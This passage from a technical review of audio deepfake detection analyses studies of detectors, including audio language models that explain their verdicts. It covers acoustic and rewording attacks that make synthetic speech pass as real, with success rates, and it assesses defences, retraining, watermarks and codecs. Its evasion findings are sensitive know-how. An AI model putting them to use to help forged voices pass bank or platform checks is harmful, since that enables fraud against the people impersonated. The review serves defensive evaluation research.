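Why it had this effect is unclear. Explanations filtered through Qwen2-Audio might have taught the other models an awkward style of reasoning that made them vulnerable to rewording, which would be consistent with Qwen2-Audio's low linguistic success rate in the first experiment. But that would not explain why acoustic attacks became more effective. Repeating the training several times on each set of explanations would at least show how much the rates vary by chance.

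### Coherence and dissonance

The other half of *SARA* examines the detectors' explanations, which may help an investigator notice that something is wrong even when the verdict is mistaken. Nguyen and colleagues measure this in two ways.

*Reasoning-verdict coherence* is the share of a model's comments that support its own verdict. If a model writes that a speaker's pitch never changes and then concludes that the clip is synthetic, the comment is coherent with the verdict, even if the speaker is a real person reading a list aloud.

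*Reasoning-verdict dissonance* applies only when the verdict is wrong. Suppose a synthetic clip has a metallic ring, and the model mentions the ring but concludes that the clip is real. The comment contradicts the verdict, so a careful reader might catch the error.

Let $E(r, v)$ be 1 if comment $r$ supports verdict $v$ and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{coherence} = \text{average of } E(r, v) \text{ over all clips}$$

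$$\text{dissonance} = \text{average of } 1 - E(r, v) \text{ over clips with a wrong verdict}$$

Another language model, Qwen3-8B, classifies whether a comment supports the verdict. Nguyen and colleagues trained it for the task and checked it against 100 explanations they had labelled themselves. The definition has no category for a comment that points neither way. If the model applies it strictly, "the speaker talks at a moderate pace" counts as dissonance when the verdict is wrong, even though the comment would not alert anyone to the error.

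The two measures also overlap. If $e$ is the share of wrong verdicts and $C$ is the coherence of the explanations for correct ones, then

$$\text{coherence} = (1 - e)\,C + e\,(1 - \text{dissonance})$$

When an attack makes every verdict wrong, coherence is 1 minus dissonance. This happened to Gemma-3n with the American female voice, where the attack success rate was 100%, coherence was 95.3% and dissonance was 4.7%. The last two figures are therefore a single result, although Nguyen and colleagues treat them as two signs that the model had been thoroughly deceived. The definitions also explain some of the strong negative correlation they report between the measures (−0.79), which they interpret as a trade-off that limits these models.

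### Are linguistic attacks stealthier?

On average over the five models, coherence fell by 14.20 points under acoustic attacks and by 3.91 points under linguistic ones. The smaller drop is the main evidence for calling linguistic attacks stealthy, because the model's reasons still fit its verdict even though the verdict is wrong. The changes varied widely between models. The table gives the change in coherence in percentage points, and dissonance before and after the attack in per cent.

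| Model | Coherence, acoustic | Coherence, linguistic | Dissonance, acoustic | Dissonance, linguistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | −8.2 | −7.3 | 46.0 → 29.2 | 2.8 → 9.6 |
| Granite | −14.6 | −18.4 | 17.2 → 27.8 | 22.1 → 9.9 |
| Phi-4 | −13.1 | −20.5 | 16.7 → 36.1 | 34.4 → 33.4 |
| Gemma-3n | −27.4 | +22.9 | 83.4 → 67.9 | 12.6 → 11.2 |

Rewording damaged coherence more than acoustic attacks did in Granite and Phi-4, and about as much in Qwen2-Audio. The average fall under linguistic attacks was small largely because Gemma-3n's coherence rose by 22.9 points, which cancelled most of the losses in the other models. In the other three models in the table, coherence fell by an average of 15.4 points under linguistic attacks and 12.0 under acoustic ones. An early analysis of these four models found no significant difference in coherence after the two kinds of attack (75.9% and 67.5%).

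Averaged over the four models, dissonance after the attack was 40% in the acoustic test and 16% in the linguistic one. The difference was significant, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that acoustic attacks set off a "silent alarm" in the explanation. But dissonance was already 41% and 18% before the attack, so the gap probably comes from the recordings or from the kinds of mistake the models made on them. Acoustic attacks raised dissonance in Granite and Phi-4 and lowered it in Qwen2-Audio and Gemma-3n.

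Some of the starting figures are also based on very few mistakes. Phi-4 had a dissonance of 57.1% for the British male voice before rewording, but it had misjudged only 0.5% of those clips. A few explanations could change that figure by tens of percentage points, and it has the same weight in Phi-4's average as the figure for each of the other three voices.

Gemma-3n's coherence was about 71% on the unaltered clips of the acoustic test, so nearly three in ten of its comments failed to support its verdict even without an attack. An investigator who treated every such mismatch as a sign of tampering would therefore get many false alarms.

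### Explanations from models that hear poorly

Because a coherent explanation can still be false, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the models could recognize the audio features they described. They gave the models questions about 2,621 clips from two existing tests of audio understanding, sorted by the six aspects. Qwen2-Audio had the highest average score, 49.40%. Averaged over the five models, scores were lowest for speed (40.54%) and highest for liveliness (54.24%).

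Some of the questions test skills that a detector doesn't need. Those on speaking style include telling similar-sounding words apart and guessing a speaker's background, and those on quality include separating overlapping sounds. A model could fail at these and still detect missing breaths. But a model that gets most questions about speed wrong is unreliable when it cites a speaker's pace as evidence.

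Models that perceived audio more accurately were not clearly better at detecting synthetic speech. Those that scored higher on disfluency were less accurate when they gave reasons, with a correlation of −0.945. But the correlation is based on only five models, and disfluency is one of six aspects that Nguyen and colleagues could have singled out, so chance is a reasonable explanation.

The training explanations suggest another reason for caution. In the paper's example for a synthetic clip, perfectly fluent speech without pauses or fillers is a warning sign of synthesis, but in its example for a real clip, fluent speech without pauses or fillers is typical of a calm person. Lack of variation in pitch is also used to support the verdict in both. A model trained on such pairs can learn to produce a verdict first and then present any feature of the clip as a reason for it. Its explanations would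 be highly coherent but contain almost no information about the recording.

Newer work tries to base explanations on the sound. Chen and colleagues put measured acoustic features into the prompt. *VeriSpoof* (2026) goes further by restricting its model to statements that a separate program can check. For example, a claim about the noise level or digital silence must match a measurement of the waveform. The model must label a recording synthetic if it has identified at least one synthetic passage and genuine if it has identified none, so the verdict cannot contradict the evidence given for it. However, some checks rely on a log of how each recording was made, which an investigator with an anonymous file does not have.

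*SEAR* (2026), a benchmark for audio language models, scores the verdict, the acoustic evidence and the written rationale separately. Running acoustic and linguistic attacks on such a benchmark would help show where a model fails. If noise kept the model from measuring pitch, its evidence score should fall. If rewording changed the verdict while the model still measured everything correctly, the problem would be how it weighs the evidence.

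### Spotting an attack from the explanation

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell whether a clip had been attacked, using data from the model's output rather than the recording. Its best F1 score was 77.59%. If half the clips had been attacked, a program that flagged every clip would score 66.7%, so the improvement is modest. On the second dataset, the score was only 53.65%.

The paper describes this as detection from the reasoning, but besides the coherence of each aspect, the classifier uses a "prediction score", apparently the model's confidence in its verdict. In the separate analyses of linguistic and acoustic attacks, this score had the largest coefficient of any feature. Coherence on prosody also helped, since a comment on prosody that no longer supported the verdict raised the estimated probability of an attack by about 6 percentage points.

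The classifier's remaining features are the hearing scores from the previous test. Each score is an average for a whole model, so it is the same for every clip the model judges. The classifier can use these scores to identify which model wrote the explanation, but they contain no information about the recording.

In separate analyses, the best classifier detected linguistic attacks with an F1 score of 87.10% and acoustic attacks with 76.97%, even though linguistic attacks are supposed to be stealthier.

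One reason both can be true is that "stealthy" refers to the small average change in coherence, and a classifier does not need the average to change. If it can tell which model wrote an explanation, it can learn that low coherence is suspicious in Phi-4 and high coherence is suspicious in Gemma-3n, even though the two shifts cancel in the average.

The other reason is the detector's prediction score, which TAPAS uses to choose its wording, so an attacked clip tends to score differently from the original. The score's coefficient for linguistic attacks was 1.37, about six times the size of the largest coherence coefficient. If the unattacked examples were the original synthetic clips, most of which the models had caught, a confident "real" verdict would be a good sign of an attack. That sign would be useless in a bank, where most callers are real and should get the same verdict. A test that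 included unaltered bona fide speech would show how much of the 87.10% remains.

### A fair comparison

A fair test would start both attacks from the same recordings, made from one set of scripts in the same voices with the same software. It would need many more than four voices, and detectors that catch most of the clips before any attack. Kokoro is a risky choice because Dehdashtian and colleagues found that AASIST passed every Kokoro clip as real, even when the scripts came from a language model that had no feedback from the detector. That left no room for an attack to increase the number of missed clips.

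Both attacks should then have the same number of queries. Searching for an acoustic attack is feasible. In *Proteus*, Müller and colleagues sent 4,847 altered versions of eight clips to their detector, or about 600 per clip, which is roughly ten times as many as TAPAS uses per sentence. Setting both budgets at 60 would be simple, but plotting success against the number of queries would be better, since one attack might lead after a single attempt and the other after a hundred. Each search also needs a control that makes the same number of random attempts, so that researchers can separate the effect of the search from that of the alteration.

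For the same number of queries, a linguistic attack takes more work than an acoustic one, because each new wording requires a new synthetic recording, whereas an acoustic attack only processes an existing one. The difference is small with a fast synthesiser. Nguyen and colleagues report that Kokoro can make 10,000 recordings in about 832 seconds on one graphics processor, or twelve a second. With a commercial service that charges for each recording, the new recordings could cost more than the detector.

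Limits on quality are the hardest part to match because the two attacks do different kinds of damage. Noise can make words hard to hear, while rewording leaves them clear but may change their meaning. *Proteus* limits the word error rate and requires the voice to stay recognisable. TAPAS requires the new sentence to be similar in meaning to the old one. A word error rate of 0.15 can't be compared directly with a similarity of 90%. Researchers could instead play both kinds of altered recording to human listeners, ask whether the message is the same and whether anything sounds suspicious, and compare only attacks that listeners accept equally often.

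Both attacks should aim at the same error, which for a forger is a synthetic clip passing as real. The effect on real speech needs a separate test. Researchers can alter real recordings to test acoustic attacks, and ask people to read the original and reworded scripts aloud to test linguistic ones. They should keep the detector's threshold where it was before the attack and report the share of real speakers rejected at that threshold.

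With the same clips in both tests, researchers can compare the attacks clip by clip. Suppose that, of 1,000 synthetic clips a detector catches, both attacks work on 300, only the linguistic attack on 200, only the acoustic attack on 100, and neither on 400. The linguistic attack then has a success rate of 50% and the acoustic attack 40%, and the difference comes entirely from the 300 clips on which only one attack works. If most of those clips are in one voice, the result is about that voice. Researchers can also give the same clip both new wording and altered sound, a test that *SARA* lacks. If the two attacks exploit different weaknesses, the combination should work on many of the 400 clips on which neither works alone.

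The test should include several detectors with different training, because the better attack may depend on the detector. CLAD was trained on altered audio, so an acoustic attack should be less effective against it. In a test of 100 sentences, however, Nguyen and colleagues reduced CLAD's detection rate for OpenAI's synthetic speech from 86% to 4% by rewording the text.

No later study appears to meet these conditions. *FoeGlass* compares scripts written with and without feedback, which isolates the effect of the search better than *SARA* does, but it has no acoustic attack. *Proteus* has an acoustic search with limits on quality, but it has no linguistic attack and covers only eight clips and one company's detector. The two designs could be combined using existing methods, given a shared set of recordings and the same limit on queries.

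## Training detectors to withstand altered speech

Most defences against acoustic attacks train a detector to give the same result before and after a harmless change to a clip. If $X$ is the clip, $T$ is the change and $f$ is the detector's score, the aim is to bring $f(T(X))$ close to $f(X)$. The simplest method is augmentation, in which software alters some of the training clips at random and keeps their labels.

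Training can only teach a detector to use evidence that is still in the recording. Suppose all the faults of a vocoder lie above 4 kHz and a filter removes everything above 4 kHz. The filtered clip contains no sign of synthesis, so a detector can only guess whether it is synthetic. Another problem is that some alterations, such as those made by phase vocoders and neural codecs, leave marks like those of synthesis. A detector that learns to ignore these marks in altered human speech may start to ignore them in synthetic speech too.

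### CLAD's two losses

Wu and colleagues built CLAD to resist the alterations they had used as attacks. In CLAD, AASIST without its final layer turns a clip into a vector, and a one-layer classifier labels the vector. They trained the shortened AASIST for 150 passes over the data with two losses, then added the classifier and trained for ten more.

The first loss is contrastive. The software makes two randomly altered versions of each clip, perhaps one with rain and one with a fade, and the network learns to give them vectors that point in the same direction. Vectors from different clips should point in different directions. In symbols,

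$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(q_i^{\top}k_i^{+}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(q_i^{\top}k_j/\tau)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of clips in a batch, $q_i$ and $k_i^{+}$ are the vectors of the two versions of clip $i$, and the $k_j$ are $K$ = 6,144 stored vectors from earlier clips. The product $q_i^{\top}k$ measures how similar two vectors are in direction. The temperature $\tau$, set at 0.07, magnifies differences in similarity. If $q_i$ has a similarity of 0.9 to $k_i^{+}$ and 0.5 to a stored vector, the term for $k_i^{+}$ is about 300 times as large.

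This loss ignores the labels. It pushes apart two recordings of real people as readily as a real and a synthetic one, which is a poor preparation for sorting speech into two classes. The second loss, which Wu and colleagues call length loss, brings in the labels through the length of the vector, which the contrastive loss does not use:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{len}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[y_i\,w\,\lVert q_i\rVert + (1-y_i)\max(m-\lVert q_i\rVert,\,0)\Bigr]$$

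The label $y_i$ is 1 for bona fide speech and 0 for synthetic speech. A bona fide clip adds to the loss in proportion to the length of its vector, so training shortens it. A synthetic clip adds to the loss only if its vector is shorter than the margin $m$, which is 4. The weight $w$ is 9, which roughly makes up for the nine synthetic clips per bona fide clip in the training data. A vector of length 1 adds 9 to the loss if the clip is bona fide and 3 if it is synthetic.

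This gathers bona fide speech around the origin and leaves synthetic speech anywhere outside a sphere. Wu and colleagues chose this arrangement because bona fide speech varies less than the output of different synthesisers. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} + 2\mathcal{L}_{\text{len}}$.

### How well CLAD resists altered sound

CLAD's false acceptance rate was 1.11% on unaltered clips and no higher than 1.63% in any of the 33 tests that applied a single alteration. After the half-sine fade, AASIST accepted 31.2% of synthetic clips as real, while CLAD accepted 0.8%. With the volume turned down to a tenth, AASIST accepted 9.1% and CLAD accepted 0.06%.

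Wu and colleagues trained the same network in four ways, all with the same alterations, to find out which part of the method mattered. The table gives false acceptance rates in per cent.

| Training | Unaltered | Worst result | Alteration in the worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain augmentation | 3.02 | 11.47 | Half-sine fade |
| Augmentation and length loss | 2.00 | 13.87 | Half volume |
| Contrastive loss only | 4.36 | 5.89 | Ticking clock |
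| Both losses (CLAD) | 1.11 | 1.63 | Resampling to 17,000 Hz |

Plain augmentation removed almost two thirds of the false acceptances that the fade caused in AASIST. Contrastive training made the results more even across alterations but gave the worst rate on unaltered speech, as expected from a loss that ignores labels. Only the combination did well on both altered and unaltered speech.

The low ceiling on false acceptances depends on the detector's network. With RawNet2 in place of AASIST, the same training cut the false acceptance rate at a tenth of the volume from 36.6% to 0.4%. But the detector still accepted 7.1% of faded clips, and the rate with footsteps in the background rose from 3.0% to 6.1%.

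Wu and colleagues also left one alteration at a time out of the training. When they left out fades, 6.2% of faded clips passed, still far fewer than with AASIST. When they left out volume changes, about 7% of the quiet clips passed, hardly better than AASIST's 9.1%. Leaving out each of the other six alterations reveals little, because AASIST had handled those without special training.

As in their attack experiments, Wu and colleagues altered only the synthetic clips, so a detector that simply rejected altered recordings would also have scored well. CLAD's results show some sign of this. Its false acceptance rate would have stayed near 1.11% if the alterations had no effect, but it fell below that in 28 of the 33 tests, and to 0.03% for speech slowed by a tenth. CLAD may therefore also reject more real speakers when their recordings are altered in the same ways.

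Abdullah and colleagues altered both real and synthetic speech, but only by compression. CLAD's training did not include compression, yet at 12 kilobits per second with common formats, its equal error rate on ASVspoof 2019 was 4.1%, against 13.1% for AASIST. With neural codecs the advantage almost disappeared (6.9% against 7.5%). On two other datasets, CLAD had equal error rates of 36% and 41% even on unaltered speech, so its resistance to edits did not make it reliable on unfamiliar speech.

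### Noisy training data, larger models and enhancement

Fine-tuning the whole network makes a detector more robust to noise than training only a classifier on top of a frozen encoder. When Sen and colleagues fine-tuned their encoders on noisy speech, the equal error rate was about 10 to 15 percentage points lower than with frozen encoders at signal-to-noise ratios between 10 and 0 dB. The improvement was smaller in cleaner speech. They trained only the final layer for three passes through the data, then the whole network for five passes at a tenth of the learning rate. A moderate share of noisy clips worked best, since too many or too few made the detector specialise in one condition. The frozen detectors seem to have trained on the same noisy mixture, so the 10 to 15 points measure the benefit of adjusting the encoder, not of adding noise to the training data.

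To test augmentation, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Wave2Vec2BERT, the most robust of their ten detectors, on clips altered by pitch shifting, time stretching, Opus compression and the neural codec EnCodec. Accuracy improved most on compressed speech, but it also improved clearly on shifted and stretched speech. Results under noise became more consistent, although the added training clips contained no noise. They also fine-tuned five sizes of the speech recogniser Whisper as detectors. Larger versions were more robust to noise, edits and compression, but each increase in size brought a smaller gain. They present these results as graphs, so the exact improvements are hard to give.

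Their speech enhancer, Adobe's Podcast Enhance, helped with MP3-compressed clips as well as noisy ones, with modest gains elsewhere. But enhancement also alters speech, which can make detectors less accurate. In the June 2025 study that compares detectors with watermarks, a different neural enhancer raised AASIST's equal error rate on clips without added noise from 0.8% to 17.2%, and that of wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST from 0.2% to 11.6%. An operator who enhances every recording could therefore lose more accuracy on clean calls than they gain on noisy ones.

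All these defences require someone to choose the right alterations in advance. In *Proteus*, Müller and colleagues use a search to choose them. Resemble AI takes the chains of effects that move the detector's score furthest, applies them to both real and synthetic clips, and adds the results to the detector's training data. It then retrains the detector and searches again, which tests whether the retraining worked and may reveal new weaknesses. This is sensible because a fixed test set stops being informative once a detector has learned it. But the paper gives no error rates before and after retraining, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

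### Attacks that survive retraining

In *DeePen*, Müller and colleagues trained wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST on unaltered speech and then retrained it with all 17 of their effects, repeating each training five times. Mean accuracy on ASVspoof 2019 rose from 82.0% to 94.9%. Accuracy remained well below that mean for three effects: high-pass filtering (85.7%), time stretching (84.5%) and pitch shifting (80.2%).

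Retraining reduced one kind of error but increased the other, which the averages don't show. The table gives the percentage of clips classified correctly before and after retraining, with about 100 test clips in each class for each effect.

| Effect | Bona fide speech | Synthetic speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 → 100 | 99.2 → 98.2 |
| Background music | 75.0 → 98.4 | 93.2 → 88.2 |
| Echo | 20.0 → 96.8 | 99.8 → 90.4 |
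| High-pass filter | 2.0 → 97.2 | 99.6 → 74.2 |
| Time stretch | 3.0 → 94.8 | 100 → 74.2 |
| Pitch shift | 11.0 → 95.2 | 99.0 → 65.2 |

Before retraining, the detector labelled nearly all pitch-shifted speech as synthetic, so it wrongly rejected real speakers, but forgers gained nothing by shifting the pitch. After retraining, it accepted real speakers again, but it also accepted about 35% of pitch-shifted synthetic clips. The retrained detector is much better overall, though a bank worried mainly about impostors might have preferred the old one.

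One would expect this drawback if the detector had been using phase errors or similar marks as evidence of synthesis and had to learn to tolerate them. More training examples might reduce the remaining errors, but no method can correct errors on any clips in which the shift has destroyed the difference between real and synthetic speech.

Detectors can learn to withstand some effects without training on examples of them. Training on nine of the 17 effects gave a mean accuracy of 94.6%, almost as good as training on all 17, although Müller and colleagues chose the nine partly from results on the same attacks. Training on time-stretched speech alone improved accuracy on pitch-shifted speech by 24.1 percentage points, slightly more than training on pitch-shifted speech did. The two effects may leave similar marks, because the pitch shifter begins by stretching the clip with the same phase vocoder.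 This is more likely than the paper's explanation, that stretching also changes the pitch, because the stretching function is designed to keep pitch constant.

Abdullah and colleagues ran into a comparable trade with neural codecs. Their detector, PCL-NET, learns from each clip and a compressed copy of it, with an extra loss for any difference between the two representations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert z_i - z_i^{c}\rVert_1$$

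Here $z_i$ represents the original and $z_i^{c}$ the compressed copy. The loss sums the absolute differences between their entries and, unlike CLAD's contrastive loss, does not push different clips apart.

A network trained with compressed speech had a reported average equal error rate of 12.77% under neural codecs, compared with 28.67% for seven existing detectors. A fairer baseline is the same network trained without compressed speech, which averaged about 24%. Nearly all the improvement over that baseline came from one of the three test sets, Fake-or-Real, where the rate fell from 41.9% to 9.8%. On the In The Wild set, the rate stayed at about 23% for compressed speech and rose from 8.3% to 18.0% for uncompressed speech.

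Many recent synthesisers produce their final waveform with a neural codec, so codec marks can be evidence of synthesis. Training a detector to tolerate these marks raised the equal error rate from 21.8% to 31.3% on one collection of such speech, but lowered it from 29.4% to 23.1% on another. The training therefore does not always increase errors, but a detector trained this way needs testing on codec-based synthesisers before anyone relies on it.

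### Rewording gets past a hardened detector

A detector that withstands altered sound may still fail when the wording changes. When Nguyen and colleagues attacked CLAD with TAPAS, rewording reversed 91.6% of CLAD's correct classifications for a male voice from the F5 synthesiser and 95.3% for a voice from OpenAI.

CLAD's training may explain the failures. The two versions of a training clip always contain the same words, so the network never learns that different wordings should be classified the same way. The contrastive loss even pushes different sentences apart when they come from the same synthesiser and voice. That could make the detector more sensitive to wording than ordinary training would, but no result has yet shown this. Running TAPAS on CLAD and on plain AASIST, which share a network, would test it. Nguyen and colleagues instead compared CLAD with AASIST-2, which has a different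 front end. Averaged over nine voices, the attack succeeded 51% of the time against CLAD and 56% against AASIST-2.

Unfamiliar speech is another possible cause. CLAD was trained on speech from the six generators in the ASVspoof 2019 training set, and its high error rates on other datasets suggest that many clips from a new synthesiser score close to the threshold. A small change of any kind could then move their scores across it.

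Training on more varied wording and voices might help with both problems. A developer could synthesise several paraphrases of each script in many voices and penalise differences between their scores, much as PCL-NET penalises differences between a clip and its compressed copy. Comparing scores would be better than comparing whole representations, which should differ because the paraphrases contain different sounds. The developer could also use the *Proteus* routine to find rewordings that the detector misclassifies and add them to its training data.

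Nguyen and colleagues recommend making detectors robust to linguistic variation but do not test a method for doing so. They retrained on scripts common to both classes, which balanced the wording but left far less of it to learn from, so the result is weak evidence on whether varied wording helps.

The benefit of varied training also depends on why rewording a script fools detectors. If chance differences between recordings explain most of its success, synthesising each original script ten times would help as much as synthesising ten paraphrases. An experiment should compare both kinds of training, using equal numbers of clips, and test on voices and synthesisers left out of the training. It also needs recordings of people reading the paraphrases aloud. Otherwise the unusual wordings would occur only in synthetic speech, and the detector could learn to reject real speakers who use them.

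### Watermarks compared with detectors

A company that makes speech software can add a watermark to its output, so that detection doesn't depend on finding accidental traces. A watermark is a message hidden in the sound, too faint to hear, that a matching program can read. Rewording the script should not remove it, because the software marks all the speech it generates.

In June 2025, Wu and colleagues (a different team from the Wu and colleagues behind CLAD) compared two watermarking systems with two detectors. Timbre hides its message in the strength of the frequencies in each short frame and leaves the phase unchanged. AudioSeal uses a neural network to add the message to the recording. The researchers trained both systems on ASVspoof 2019 and gave bona fide and synthetic clips 16-bit messages that differed in every bit.

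To compare the systems on equal error rate, they turned the 16 recovered bits into a single score. Let $s_l$ be the reader's confidence that bit $l$ is 1, and let $b_l$ be +1 if the "real" message has a 1 there and −1 if it has a 0. With $L$ = 16 bits, the score is

$$s = \frac{2}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} b_l\,s_l$$

Each bit thus counts as a vote for "real" or "synthetic", and a few damaged bits may not change the result. The table gives equal error rates (%) on ASVspoof 2019.

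| Change | AASIST | wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST | Timbre | AudioSeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| White noise, 5 to 15 dB | 18.06 | 1.95 | 17.60 | 15.83 |
| Simulated room echo | 35.49 | 4.41 | 0.00 | 57.08 |
| Time stretch | 66.53 | 44.42 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Pitch shift, up to 5 semitones | 66.12 | 48.36 | 52.62 | 47.30 |
| Opus compression | 36.27 | 27.55 | 17.35 | 47.38 |
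| WavTokenizer (a neural codec) | 17.84 | 15.92 | 50.12 | 60.95 |
| Average of all 17 changes | 23.77 | 12.41 | 8.87 | 24.29 |

The watermark Timbre was the most robust system on average, but the other watermark, AudioSeal, did no better than the detector AASIST, so the choice of system matters more than the choice between watermarks and detectors. Time stretching made both detectors fail but left both watermarks intact. Pitch shifting made all four systems fail. Timbre probably failed because the resampling step moves the sound to new frequencies, while the watermark reader still looks for the message at the old ones. AudioSeal's training had included something similar to pitch shifting, but this didn't help much.

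The experiment favors watermarks because every clip carried one. Most recordings of real people have none, and a forger can choose software that adds none or switch the marking off in open software. A missing watermark is therefore poor evidence that a recording is real. Finding one is much stronger evidence that the recording is synthetic, because if an unmarked clip produced 16 random bits, the chance that all of them matched a given message would be 1 in 65,536. A platform could sensibly look for known watermarks first and run an ordinary detector on clips that have none.

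### Codecs that preserve the traces

When compression destroys the evidence, another option is to change the codec. In *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) first worked out which class of speech each codec damages, by compressing only the bona fide clips in one test and only the synthetic clips in another. DAC and EnCodec mainly made real speech look synthetic at low bitrates, while X-Codec mainly removed the signs of synthesis from synthetic speech. Retraining a detector is more likely to help with the first kind of damage, since the evidence may still be there.

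In September 2026 they published a modified version of DAC. They kept the original network fixed and added small trainable layers before and after the step that turns the sound into code, which made the network 1.75% larger. The training loss rewards good sound and, using a fixed copy of AASIST, penalises the codec unless the decoded clip scores clearly on the correct side of the threshold. At 0.5 kilobits per second, an extremely low rate, the equal error rates changed as follows.

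| Detector | Original DAC | Modified DAC |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 63.47% | 13.66% |
| AASIST-L, a smaller version | 45.93% | 14.78% |
| RawNet2 | 25.74% | 13.20% |

Sound quality was about the same as in a version trained for quality alone. The gain for RawNet2 is the most persuasive because Kim and colleagues did not use that detector in training, and it differs from AASIST more than AASIST-L does. All three rates are still far above those for uncompressed speech.

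The penalty also rewards the codec for making real and synthetic speech easier to separate than they were in the original recordings. The added layers may therefore have learned to do part of the detection, using the same six generators that AASIST was trained on. Tests on other datasets would show whether the codec preserves traces of synthesis in general or only those left by these six generators. Even a codec that passed would protect only the services that adopted it, since a forger can compress a recording with any other codec before sending it.
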